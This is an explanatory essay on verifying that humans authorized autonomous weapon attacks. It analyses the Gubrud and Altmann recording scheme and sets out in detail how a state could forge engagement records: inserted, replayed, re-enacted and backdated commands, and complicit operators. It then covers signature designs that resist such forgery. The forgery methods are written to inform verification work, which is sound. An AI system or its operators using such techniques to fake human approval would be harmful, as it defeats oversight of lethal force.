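# Fabricated human authorization in weapon engagement records

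## What an engagement record holds and what counts as human authorization

An autonomous weapon is one that can pick out and attack a target without a person taking part in that attack. Governments have held regular expert talks on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted a description of them. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description, which covers a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

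Some of the scientists who want to limit these weapons ask for a rule that a human must authorize every attack. Authorization here means a decision by an accountable person, before the weapon fires, to attack a particular target. The rule is hard to check because most of the evidence for that decision is in the engagement record, the data that the attacking state keeps about one attack: what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave, what the weapon did, and when. The attacking state (the host state) also builds the equipment and employs the operators. If a machine chose the target, the host state has a strong motive to add a human decision to the record afterwards. The result would be a fabricated authorization, a record of an authorization that did not take place as recorded. Inspectors from a treaty body, an international organization that does not exist yet, would have to detect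 the fabrication.

The treaty does not either. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International describes how the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped from the mandate in the last hours, which left the legal status of any future instrument open.

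The diplomatic drafts do not require a separate human decision for each attack either. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which later versions replaced, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Such limits make sense only if some engagements need no separate approval. The draft also left states to investigate incidents through their own internal mechanisms. By the summer of 2026 the text required traceability, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that requirement. The final report that states adopted in September does not fully reflect the progress the group had made, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).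 Russia's delegate said that month that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, rejected any reading of the text that would require constant direct human control.

Two physicists have worked out a version of the strict rule with records to back it, which the negotiations have not done. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) outlined the scheme in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Altmann (2024) restated it with some changes in *Verification Is Possible*. Their scheme remains the main proposal for checking human control of weapons.

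### Why the check comes after the attack

Arms inspectors usually look at hardware. If a treaty banned all uncrewed armed vehicles, they could look for bomb bays, machine guns, or the hard points under a wing that hold missiles. Altmann thinks such a ban would be best for verification but is no longer possible, because around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. The remaining option is a treaty that allows remote control but forbids the machine from deciding to attack.

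Under that treaty, the forbidden weapon and the permitted weapon can be the same object. A remotely controlled drone sends video to an operator, who picks a target and commands the drone to release its missile. In autonomous mode, the onboard computer picks the target, but the airframe, camera and missile are the same. Gubrud and Altmann warned that conversion could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

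Armed forces would regard inspection of a weapon's software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and inspectors found that the software let the weapon fire only on command, staff could upload another version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a given weapon is unable to attack on its own. Gubrud and Altmann did expect inspectors to have more success with whole weapons programs, since a militarily potent autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in autonomous mode and large tests are hard to hide. But evidence of a testing program would not show who or what chose the target in a particular attack.

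Watching attacks live would answer the question, but no army at war would allow it, because it could hamper operations and give the enemy a way to obtain useful information. So the scheme has the host state record each attack as it happens and show the record once it has lost its military value. Altmann suggests a delay of months, probably not much more than a year.

### The Gubrud and Altmann scheme, step by step

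The operator's console saves the video and other data it presents to the operator, along with commands as it receives them. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console. The recording also includes two identity codes, one for the accountable operator and one for the accountable commander, who may be the same person. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that each of them carry the code in a physical key, be personally accountable for that key at all times, and be unable to operate the weapon without it. The console extracts the part of the recording from just before target selection to shortly after the command to engage. This excerpt is the primary record of the attack, and the host state keeps it.

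A "glass box" at the console, so called because outsiders know its hardware and software, then seals the record. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, and stores it with the time the operator's command went out. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".

The weapon carries a recorder and a glass box of its own. This second box detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun, and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Gubrud and Altmann leave open whether the box should sense the shot independently, take a signal from the weapon, or do both. If the box depends on the weapon's signal, software that the host state wrote controls whether the box records a shot.

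Immediately after the engagement, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the weapon, and the weapon's glass box stores it. An inspector who later finds the identifier there has evidence that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time, and can also check that the command's timestamp is earlier than the shot's. Some weapons destroy themselves and their glass box when they attack. For these, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This is practical, but it loses the benefit of two separate sources, because both halves of the evidence now come from one control station run by the host state.

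The treaty body keeps a register of all remotely operated weapons. Its inspectors visit periodically to check that the glass boxes work and are in the right place, and to download the identifiers. Altmann adds the option of a national server from which the treaty body could download the identifiers more often over a secure channel. Anyone who broke into the treaty body's database would get only what Gubrud and Altmann call "strings of gibberish".

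The last step is disclosure. In the 2013 version, the treaty body could request a record only when it had sufficient evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Altmann's later version also lets it pick attacks at random, which is a real improvement because a state that is checked only when suspected can concentrate on avoiding suspicion. The host state hands over the file, and the inspectors run the same hash function on it and compare the result with the hash code they collected months before.

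Gubrud and Altmann also wanted the host state to be able to choose which verified details to reveal. A single hash over the whole record does not allow that, because inspectors need every bit of the file to recompute it. The console would have to hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, so that the state could reveal one and withhold the others. This is a small change at the design stage, but it cannot be made after the attack.

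Cost is a minor obstacle. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks, so they would need to add only the glass boxes, the hashing software and a way to read out the results.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one pixel in one frame of the operator's video changes roughly half of those bits. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the video.

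Hashes are usually used to detect tampering by an outsider, but here the host state that writes the record may be the one cheating. It could prepare two versions in advance, one with an operator's approval and one without, adjust them until both give the same hash, and decide later which to show. With a sound 256-bit function, finding such a pair takes around 2^128 attempts, more than any computer can make. Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 have flaws that make the search feasible, so a treaty would have to specify the function and provide for replacing it.

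A digital signature also links a message to a key. The signer has two mathematically related keys, one secret and one public. A device that holds the secret key computes the signature from that key and the hash of the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if someone has changed the message or used a different secret key. A valid signature on the command "engage target 4" is therefore good evidence that someone or something used a particular key to sign that command. It is much weaker evidence that a particular person did so, because the operator, a colleague who borrowed the key, and a program with access to the device would all produce equally valid signatures.

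### Five claims in one sentence

"A human authorized this attack" sounds like a single statement of fact. An inspector who wants to accept it on the strength of a record has to establish five things, and they get harder on the way down:

1. The file is unchanged since the glass box sealed it.
2. A certain key processed the command.
3. A living person, and no program, gave the command.
4. That person was the operator named in the record.
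5. That operator judged this target, and did so before the weapon fired.

A matching hash establishes only one item on the list, that the file is unchanged. Suppose the console's software writes an "engage" command into the record although no operator gave one. The glass box hashes the file with the false entry in it. When the inspectors recompute the hash a year later, it matches because the file, including the false entry, hasn't changed.

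A hash function cannot ensure that the information is "correct and complete", although Altmann offers it as the method for doing so. Whether a record is correct depends on what went into the file before it was sealed, and whether the records are complete depends on whether every shot reached a glass box. Once the treaty body holds the hash code, the host state can no longer change its account, so it must settle on a false one before then. If inspectors visit twice a year and the state's engineers have found a way into the glass box, the state may have months after the attack to do this.

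A failed check does not prove that the machine acted alone. A hash mismatch may result from forgery or a damaged disk. If the weapon's box lacks the console's identifier, no console may have been involved, or jamming may have cut the link just after the command arrived.

The scheme offers supporting evidence of who gave a command, but the quality of that evidence is uneven. Film of hands on the controls suggests a living operator, but it is hard to identify a person by their hands. The physical key is tied to a named person, but anyone who has it can use it. Gubrud and Altmann write that proving a command was the action of a particular person "is difficult", and they promise only an evidence trail that is hard to forge.

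The hardest thing to establish is that the operator judged the target, because no instrument in the scheme measures judgement. The inspector can see what was on the screen and how long the operator had to look at it, but has to infer the rest. It is also unclear how much judgement a rule should demand. Gubrud and Altmann object to the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires an operator to "select" the target but does not explain whether the operator must move a cursor onto the image or need only say "Go".

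Gubrud and Altmann's own standard is strict: a commander must hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants and to weigh the military aim against the harm to civilians. The commander must have this information without relying on the machine's assessment, its target recognition or any preprocessing of the raw data. Read literally, this excludes much of what a modern console does to an image before anyone sees it. They would also allow the treaty to require two unmistakable actions from the operator, one to select the target wherever there is any ambiguity and one to fire. A second action gives an inspector more to examine, though a person can perform both without thinking.

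### Fabricated authorization and hollow approval

Suppose a drone on patrol identifies a truck as a rocket launcher and destroys it while nobody at the console is making any decision. If staff add an operator's approval to the record that evening, they have fabricated the authorization.

In the other, a lieutenant is sitting at the console. A red frame labeled "hostile" appears around a truck, and she presses the button within a second, as she has done for the previous forty frames, without looking at the truck. The drone fires. Every entry in this record is true, because a living person, correctly named, gave the command in time. But her approval is called hollow because she did not judge the target.

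A fabricated authorization records an event that did not happen, so a clock, a radio transmission or a witness may contradict it. A search for tampering will not detect a hollow approval, because the record contains no false entry. An inspector has to look for evidence in the operator's working conditions instead: the layout of the screen, the number of targets per hour and the seconds spent on each. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that the operator of a distant weapon perceives it only through the interface, and that artificial intelligence worsens an existing risk that operators trust the technology too much.

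Whether a hollow approval breaks the rule depends on how the rule is worded. Puscas notes that a system that finds targets by machine learning and leaves the decision to a human operator is not autonomous as such. On that view, the lieutenant's drone is an ordinary remotely operated weapon that she used badly. But the attack was a violation under Gubrud and Altmann's standard, because she relied on the machine's label.

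I think most readers of Altmann would agree that a state might forge approvals, even when it can easily get hollow ones, for the same reasons it wanted autonomous weapons in the first place.

A hollow approval still requires a person, a working radio link and a second or two of delay. Altmann says speed is probably the strongest military motive for autonomy, because against a roughly equal enemy, the seconds lost to communication and human reaction can mean losing the target or the weapon. A force that gains its advantage by leaving the human out would lose it by waiting for even a hollow approval, but would keep it if it falsified the record instead.

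### How much certainty to expect

Altmann believes that inspectors can check compliance after the fact with "an adequate degree of certainty". The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, was more pessimistic. Altmann quotes its judgement that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable" and its recommendation to pursue technical means of verifying future agreements.

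Altmann agrees with the commission that nobody can verify in advance what a weapon's software is able to do. They disagree about the records, and there his argument doesn't fully support his confidence. He writes that a matching hash would prove the authenticity of the data, but it would show only that the data had not been altered, not that they were true. He also says that researchers still need to develop the glass boxes and test them in simulations, write rules for weapons that self-destruct, run hardware trials with the cooperation of states, and study systematically how a state might cheat and what would stop it. Until someone has done that last study, his description of the scheme as "adequate" is a prediction.

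## How a state could make an autonomous attack look authorized

How a state might cheat depends on what it controls, and under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme it controls nearly everything. The host state builds or buys the console and the weapon, writes their software, issues the keys, sets the clocks, commands the staff and stores the records. Even the glass boxes are inside its military equipment, on guarded bases.

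*Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) lists restrictions that inspectors of nuclear warheads would probably have to accept. The host country would supply and handle the measuring equipment, while inspectors could watch its staff and give them instructions. Anything that had recorded classified information would stay in the country, and the inspectors could not analyze it. If armed forces applied the same rule to a console that had shown live targeting video, inspectors could never take it apart after an attack.

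The usual remedy is random selection. The host lays out several identical units, and the inspectors choose one to install and another to dismantle at home. This works only if the units are identical and nobody swaps one after the choice. Hauck and colleagues list fire alarms, medical emergencies and birthday cakes among the distractions that could cover a swap. They also warn about pressures that look legitimate, such as a tight schedule that steers inspectors towards the easiest unit to reach.

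Control of the list of trusted keys matters as much as control of the machines. The manual for *NovaFabric* (2026), software that records what AI agents do, warns that whoever controls this list "decides which key counts as which person". Unless a treaty gives the list to someone else, the host state keeps it and can issue a second key in a lieutenant's name without telling her.

### What the host state does not control

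Outside clocks and intercepts are useful for checking the engagement record because the host state can't rewrite them. The enemy's receivers may have recorded the drone's radio link, and its radar may have tracked the missile. Third states also have satellites and listening posts. The missile leaves fragments and a burned vehicle, and someone nearby may have filmed the explosion. The host state can't edit this evidence either, although it can clear the site if its troops hold the ground.

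Iraq ran into such a limit in the 1990s, when United Nations inspectors were looking for its biological weapons. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* recounts that the inspectors found 22 tonnes of unused growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, but another 20 tonnes were missing. Iraq claimed that hospitals had used them for diagnosis. The inspectors rejected this because the types and amounts Iraq had imported, which it could no longer change, were wrong for hospital tests and pointed to industrial production.

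A crater looks the same whether a person or a computer chose the target. Outsiders can often establish when a weapon fired, and sometimes whether a radio transmitted, but they can rarely observe the decision to attack.

### The example: a shot at 14:03:07.4

Suppose a drone patrolling a road fires a missile at 14:03:07.4 at a truck that its onboard computer has classified as a rocket launcher. No operator takes part. A year later, the host state gives the treaty body an engagement record in which a lieutenant approves the attack at 14:03:05.1, 2.3 seconds before the shot. The record contains the drone's video, a film of hands on the controls, the lieutenant's identity code and the command to engage. The record's hash matches the one the inspectors collected.

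The forged approval has to come before the shot, but long enough after the truck appears on the screen for a person to have looked at it. If the drone first detected the truck at 14:03:06.9 and fired half a second later, no approval time would be believable. The state would have to either make the drone wait, losing the speed it wanted from autonomy, or falsify the video or the times as well.

### Commands inserted during the attack

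A state could have software on the console insert the approval during the attack. The drone reports the truck, and at 14:03:05.1 a program enters the command as if the lieutenant had pressed the button. The console sends the command by radio, the drone fires, and the glass boxes seal their data within seconds. The recorded times and transmission are real, but the entry showing that a person gave the command is false.

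A few programmers have to build the fabrication software, and someone has to order it. After that, it works for every attack without further effort. If the lieutenant is at the console, she sees a missile launch that she did not order, so she has to be in on the secret. If she is elsewhere, the console has to add old or artificial footage of her hands live, before the glass box seals the record. The missing button press is therefore the hardest trace to remove, because the footage should show a finger pressing a real button at 14:03:05.1.

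The method saves the time a person would need to react, but it doesn't remove the delay of the radio link, and it fails if the enemy jams the link. The state would need another source of approval for a drone that fires on its own while out of contact.

### Commands inserted afterwards

Staff could instead add the command that evening. If they can also get into the glass box, they can alter its record until the treaty body receives the hash code. Hourly uploads would cut that period from months to less than an hour.

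A state can still forge an authorization when the records are linked in a hash chain. In such a chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it, so changing one entry breaks every later link. But someone who rewrites the whole log can recompute the whole chain, as *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) explains for the logs of software that tests computer security. The rewrite can be detected only if a code from the original chain was deposited where the forger cannot reach it.

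People with maintenance access might be able to add the command without advanced hacking skills. Britain's Post Office kept its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. According to a Post Office summary of a court judgment on Horizon, Fujitsu had broad powers to edit branch data remotely, and the controls on those powers were "inadequate". Weapon consoles also need maintenance, so an inspector should ask who can write to their storage during that work.

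The closest precedent for a state altering records before giving them to inspectors comes from sport. According to a legal note by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA 2021), Russian authorities refused for years to hand over data from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, saying that criminal investigators had sealed it. WADA copied the data in January 2019. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later found that someone had altered the data before WADA's visit and while the copying was under way. The laboratory was then under the control of the Russian Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president.

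On December 17, 2018, someone set the system's clock back to November 2015, added and deleted files under the false date, and deleted the log entries that recorded the clock change. On January 8, 2019, someone set the clock back again, to May 2015, and replaced the current database with an older one, which then seemed to have been there all along. The system administrator admitted changing the clock and deleting log entries but called this maintenance. CAS did not believe him. Someone had also planted messages in which former laboratory staff seemed to be extorting money from athletes.

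The planted messages had numbers that did not follow the order of their dates. One was longer than the message it replaced, so the database had stored it in two pieces, unlike any other message. Deleted tables on the disk still held the original text. After the session of January 8, someone tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, which set the clock to August 1. A copy of the database that a whistleblower had given WADA in 2017 confirmed the rest.

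This is encouraging, but inspectors would have far less to work with than WADA did. WADA took away 23 terabytes, and its experts could search the disks for deleted data. Under Altmann's scheme, inspectors receive the record of one attack as a file, so they could not have seen the split message or the deleted tables. To find such traces, they would need a treaty that lets them copy the storage itself, which armed forces would strongly resist.

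### Replayed commands

A replayed command, unlike an inserted one, was once genuinely issued by a person. The best-known replay is in Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop during the attack.

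In the drone example, engineers take one of the lieutenant's real button presses, along with the film of her hand, and insert it into the record at 14:03:05.1. They can do this after the attack, or automatically during it if they have prepared a stock of presses. The record shows a living person with the right name, and only the connection between her press and this truck is false. She doesn't have to know, so this method needs fewer conspirators than most others.

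But she was responding to something else when she pressed, so her hand may move towards the left of the screen while the truck is on the right. The original record of her press is the hardest trace to remove. People don't repeat a movement exactly, so two records with the same movement, down to the millisecond, cannot both be genuine. If the original comes from an earlier attack, the treaty body already holds its hash, and the state can't quietly get rid of it. If it comes from a training session, nobody outside the state has a copy, and inspectors can catch the forger only if the same press turns up in two attacks.

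### Re-enactments

In January 2017 a Baltimore police officer staged a discovery of drugs in an alley for his body camera. He said at his trial that he had first found the drugs with the camera off, so he put them back, pressed record and acted out finding them, according to CBS News' *Officer Accused Of Planting Drugs Found Guilty Of Fabricating Evidence*. He had overlooked that the camera also saves the 30 seconds before the officer presses record. Those seconds appear to show him placing the bag of drugs, as BuzzFeed News' *This Shocking Video Appears To Show Baltimore Police Planting Drugs* describes. A prosecutor noticed the staging, according to a summary of the officer's appeal in Midpage's *Pinheiro v. State*, and a judge convicted the officer of fabricating evidence.

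A state could make an autonomous drone attack look authorized by staging the human decision afterward. If a drone fired on a truck at 14:03 without authorization, engineers could set a console's clock to just before 14:03 that evening and play the drone's video for a lieutenant. A camera would film her as she searched the road, found the truck, followed it with the cursor and pressed the button. The film would show a real, correctly named person responding to video of this truck, and she might even study it carefully before deciding. But the recorded time would be false, and so would the implication that her decision led to the shot.

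Re-enactment is the strongest method a state can use after the attack. An inserted command carries no evidence that a person gave it, and a replayed command comes from a different scene. A re-enactment gives inspectors real evidence of a living operator, her identity and even her judgement, so the state has to falsify only the time.

Falsifying the time is still hard. If the weapon's glass box has not been altered, it holds no matching identifier from the console for that afternoon, so the state has to alter that box too, unless the weapon destroyed itself in the attack. Other records may also show where the lieutenant really was at 14:03. If she was at the dentist, an appointment book, a gate log and her phone may all place her there, and the engineers who set the console's clock may not have thought of any of them.

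Proof of a re-enactment would show inspectors that the record was false, but not that the machine had chosen the target. If the officer in the Baltimore case was telling the truth, he feared discipline for leaving his camera off, so he restaged something that had really happened. A soldier whose recorder failed during a properly approved attack might do the same.

### Late approvals

The console might also ask for approval after the drone has fired. The lieutenant approves at 14:03:09.0, 1.6 seconds after the shot. The state can hide this by backdating her approval by 3.9 seconds, to 14:03:05.1, or by post-dating the shot by the same amount, to 14:03:11.3. Either way, the record shows an approval 2.3 seconds before the shot.

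An approval given after an attack cannot be an authorization, however carefully the operator considered it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls it "notification rather than control" when a system asks a person only after doing something irreversible.

The lieutenant may not know that she is approving the strike after the missile has launched. If the console delays the video by 3.9 seconds, she sees at 14:03:09.0 what the drone's camera recorded at 14:03:05.1. The time printed on the picture matches the backdated approval. If an inspector questions her later, she will sincerely say that she approved before the launch. Only the people who set the delay and the clocks need to know that the record is false.

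Backdating the approval is safer for the state than post-dating the shot. Suppose the missile launched at 14:03:07.4 and hit the truck ten seconds later, at 14:03:17.4. A bystander's video or a distant sensor may establish the time of impact. If the record puts the launch at 14:03:11.3, the missile has only 6.1 seconds to cover a distance that took it ten. Backdating the approval to 14:03:05.1 leaves the launch and impact at their true times. The false record then conflicts only with the radio traffic, since no command went out at 14:03:05.1, and nobody can show this unless someone was recording that frequency.

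### The complicit operator

The lieutenant might also cooperate from the start. Her orders are to press whenever the console sounds a tone. The computer chooses the truck, the tone sounds, she presses at 14:03:05.1, and the drone fires at 14:03:07.4, so nobody has to alter a file or a clock.

If the drone waits for the operator's press, her press is a hollow approval, given under orders. If it fires whether or not she presses, her press is not an authorization, because she could not have stopped the attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write code, warns of the same defect in software, where an approval step may only record that someone clicked before an action the click could not change. It recommends checking whether a refusal blocks every path to the action. Inspectors could ask to see this check performed on a drone, but the host state would choose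 which software the drone ran that day.

The operator's lapses are more revealing. She will eventually sneeze or look away and miss the tone. If the drone fires without waiting for her, the state has a shot without an approval and must use one of the other methods to fix the record. A long series of attacks with no missed tones and nearly the same delay between tone and press would also be suspicious.

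To an outsider, a complicit operator looks much like a conscientious one who trusts the machine too much. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies disarmament at Uppsala University, describes people in a process "moving at machine speed" who deferred to a targeting algorithm that lacked the information that a building was a working school. Operators in that position can approve attacks quickly without conspiring, so an inspector who sees one-second approvals cannot tell from the record whether someone ordered the operators to give them.

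### The methods compared

| Method | What is false | What remains true | Who must cooperate | Time available | Trace hardest to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command inserted during the attack | That a person gave the command | The times, the transmission, the shot | Programmers and a commander; the operator if she is present | Seconds, after long preparation | No real finger movement at the moment of the command |
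| Command inserted afterwards | The command, its time and its film | The shot and the drone's video | Staff with access to storage and glass boxes; the named operator if inspectors question her | Until the treaty body has the hash | Leftover data on the disk; no identifier on the weapon |
| Replayed command | The connection between the press and this target | A real press by the named operator | Engineers; the operator need not know | Seconds with a prepared stock; otherwise until the treaty body has the hash | The original press |
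| Re-enactment | The time of the decision and its effect on the attack | The operator, her identity and perhaps her judgement | The operator, engineers and a supervisor, for each attack | Until the treaty body has the hash | The operator's real whereabouts; no identifier on the weapon |
| Late approval, backdated | The time of the approval | The operator's press and the time of the shot | Whoever sets the console's clock; the operator need not know | Seconds if automatic; otherwise until the treaty body has the hash | No radio command at the recorded time |
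| Late approval, shot post-dated | The time of the shot | The operator's press and its time | Whoever sets the weapon's clock | Seconds if automatic; otherwise until the treaty body has the hash | The real time of the explosion |
| Complicit operator | No single entry; only the impression that she decided | The press, the times, the transmission, the shot | Every operator who takes part, and their commanders | No forgery needed, but the press must come on cue | The operators' knowledge; missed cues |

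Commands inserted live and complicit operators are the hardest cases. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, distinguishes two assurances that inspectors need: that the equipment reports accurately, and that the data came from that equipment in the right time window and was not altered afterwards. Most of the scheme protects the data, which does nothing against a command that software inserts at 14:03:05.1. Collecting the hashes earlier or using a better clock would not help. The inspector has to find out whether the console records a human command only when a human gives one.

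If the operator is complicit, even a perfect console can't reveal the deception. It would correctly record that the lieutenant pressed the button at 14:03:05.1, but the deception is in her orders. An inspector has to look for it in what she and her colleagues say, or in the pattern of many attacks.

### Preparation, people and secrecy

A defender of the scheme can answer that these methods are hard to carry out, because each needs preparation before the war, people to do the work, and years of silence afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann propose national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A state that already has drones with good operators might decide that forgery isn't worth the risk.

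Iraq's experience supports this only in part. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles without inspectors present. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), the true number was 83, and Iraq had added six to hide that it was making its own missile engines. The secret came out after August 1995, when the general who had run the weapons programs left for Jordan and Iraq began to disclose what it had hidden. But it had lasted three years, even though inspectors were in the country and many technicians knew the truth. The government then claimed that the general had ordered those technicians to keep quiet. The United States likewise hid for years that its reports about the bombing of Cambodia were false.

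The strength of the objection depends on the number of attacks. A state that re-enacts 400 attacks in a year needs 400 sessions, each with an operator, a false clock and a weapon's glass box to correct. In Moscow, someone mistyped a date within a few sessions. Using complicit operators takes less work, but 50 of them are 50 potential witnesses, some of whom will leave the army or quarrel with it. A program that inserts commands live needs only a handful of programmers, however many attacks it covers, so the difficulty of keeping the secret is a weak safeguard against it.

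The objection is also weaker against a state that cheats rarely. If ten attacks out of several thousand were autonomous, the state could take its time re-enacting them with people it trusts. If inspectors checked a random one in a hundred records, they would have about a 90 percent chance of missing all ten.

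## Signing the operator's command

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the operator's physical key supplies an identity code that is recorded next to the command. If the code is the same every time, anyone who has read it once can paste it into another record. A digital signature is harder to reuse because it is valid only for the message that was signed. How much it proves depends on what that message contains. A signature on just the words "engage target 4" would be valid for every attack in which the console had numbered a target 4.

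### What the message should contain

Designers of controls for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, have recently had to draw up a similar message. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) tie each request to the agent, the action, its target, the circumstances, the version of the rules in force, a time, and a single-use value. They also work out what goes wrong when a part is missing. For example, another agent can reuse an approval that doesn't identify the original agent, and a valid approval can cover something nobody requested if it doesn't specify the action.

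Suppose that the lieutenant in the example really does decide to attack the truck. Her signed command might contain these fields:

| Field | In the example | Fraud it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon identity | Drone 17 | Using a command to one drone to cover another drone's shot |
| Target identity | Target 4, with its map position and the time | Moving an approval from one vehicle to another |
| Hash of the image shown | The code of the frame on her screen | Pairing her approval with a picture she did not see |
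| Counter | 212 | Dropping a command from the series, or keeping two versions of one |
| Hash of the previous entry | The code of entry 211 | Slipping in or rewriting earlier entries |
| Unpredictable value from the weapon | 9C41 | Reusing an old signed command |

The command needs to include the target's position and the time as well as the target's number. If the drone loses truck number 4 behind some trees and gives that number to a bus that comes out the other side, the command should still refer to the truck. A treaty would also have to specify the exact format of the message, bit for bit. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that if people can write the same request in two ways, it may be unclear what anyone authorized.

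The image hash has a weakness, because the console computes it and the host state wrote the console's software. The software could hash the drone's real picture of a truck while showing the lieutenant a tank. Banks have a similar problem. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines et al., 2026), a paper from a company that sells payment controls, describes two people approving payments on a screen that does not match the file the bank then sends. On a weapon console, the glass box could take the picture from the cable that feeds the screen. Inspectors could also compare that picture with the film of the operator's view.

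The signing device should contain the counter, which should only ever go up. Signatures make a hash chain harder to rewrite because a forger who changes one entry must get the device to sign every later entry again. If the counter has reached 230 when the forger replaces entry 212, the device will number the replacement 231. A gap in the numbers can come from a broken device as well as from tampering, so it warrants investigation but proves little alone.

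The treaty body collects the codes long before it sees the record, and the host state will want them to reveal nothing in the meantime. But a plain hash of a short field can reveal the field's contents. If the truck must have been in one of 10,000 map squares, anyone with the code can hash all 10,000 and see which result matches. The state can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each field before hashing it, and disclosing the number together with the field.

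Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández go further and use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A state might use such a proof to show that the recorded target was outside a no-strike zone while keeping the target's position secret. But the proof would be about the position in the file, which someone may have falsified. Their prototype also leaves out the circumstances of the request, which matter a great deal in an attack.

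### An old signature answers the wrong value

The drone's glass box generates a random value for each engagement. This example uses the short value 9C41, but a real 128-bit value would have 32 hexadecimal digits. The drone sends the value at 14:03:02.0 with its picture of the truck. The lieutenant presses the button at 14:03:05.1, and her device signs a message that contains 9C41. The drone checks the signature, finds its own value in the message, and fires at 14:03:07.4.

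Suppose the drone fired without her, and engineers want to cover the shot with a command she signed in March. Her signature is genuine, but the signed message contains 52E0, and the glass box recorded that the drone sent 9C41. The values don't match, and if the engineers change the one in the message to 9C41, the signature fails verification. They would need her device to sign the altered message.

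The check is worthless if the host state can choose the value. If the drone's ordinary software generated it, engineers could make the drone send 52E0 again, and only fields such as the image hash would reveal the reuse. So the value has to come from the glass box, and inspectors should search the records for repeats. With 128 random bits, the chance of any repeat in a million attacks is less than one in 10^26, so a repeat would mean fraud or a broken generator.

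The value shows that the device signed after 14:03:02.0, because nobody knew 9C41 before then. It doesn't show that the device signed before the missile left. By the evening the engineers know the value, and the lieutenant's device can sign a correct answer to it in a re-enactment. Only something outside the state's control, such as a copy of the signature deposited abroad within seconds, could rule that out. The value prevents the reuse of an old signature, but someone who has her device can still pair a new signature with old film of her hand making the press.

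The drone could be designed to fire only after it receives a valid signature. Many American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that keep them from arming without the right code, but those locks protect the owner against thieves and rogue officers. On the drone, the party suspected of faking authorizations would write the software around the lock and could let autonomous mode bypass it.

### Who controls the key

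Even if every field is correct, a valid signature shows only that something used the lieutenant's key. Gustavus Simmons was a mathematician who worked on treaty verification at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, he writes that an arbiter can certify that a sender could have sent a message, but never that the sender did.

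The host state can get a false signature without breaking any cryptography. Simmons, in *Cryptanalysis and Protocol Failures*, uses the term protocol failure for a system that breaks down completely while its cipher remains sound, often to the shock of its designers. The failures here would be ordinary. The office that issued the lieutenant's key may have kept a copy, or a technician may have made one during a repair. Her major can take the device out of its drawer or order her to use it.

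A poorly guarded signing key also gives a state an excuse to disown a genuine command. If a signed command shows that an officer approved an attack on a hospital, the state can claim that someone stole the key. It could even publish the key, and then nobody could prove who had signed anything with it.

Copying is the easiest of these to prevent. A chip can generate the secret key internally, sign with it, and have no command for exporting it. The Arms Control Association's *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* proposes a way to avoid storing the secret at all, in which physically unclonable devices generate nuclear launch codes only when someone needs them. These devices rely on tiny accidental differences between chips that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce.

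A chip that signs whatever the console sends it protects only the signing key. The console's software could still request a signature with nobody in the room. The operator's button therefore has to connect directly to the chip, so that the chip signs only after a press. A fingerprint reader could narrow down who pressed it.

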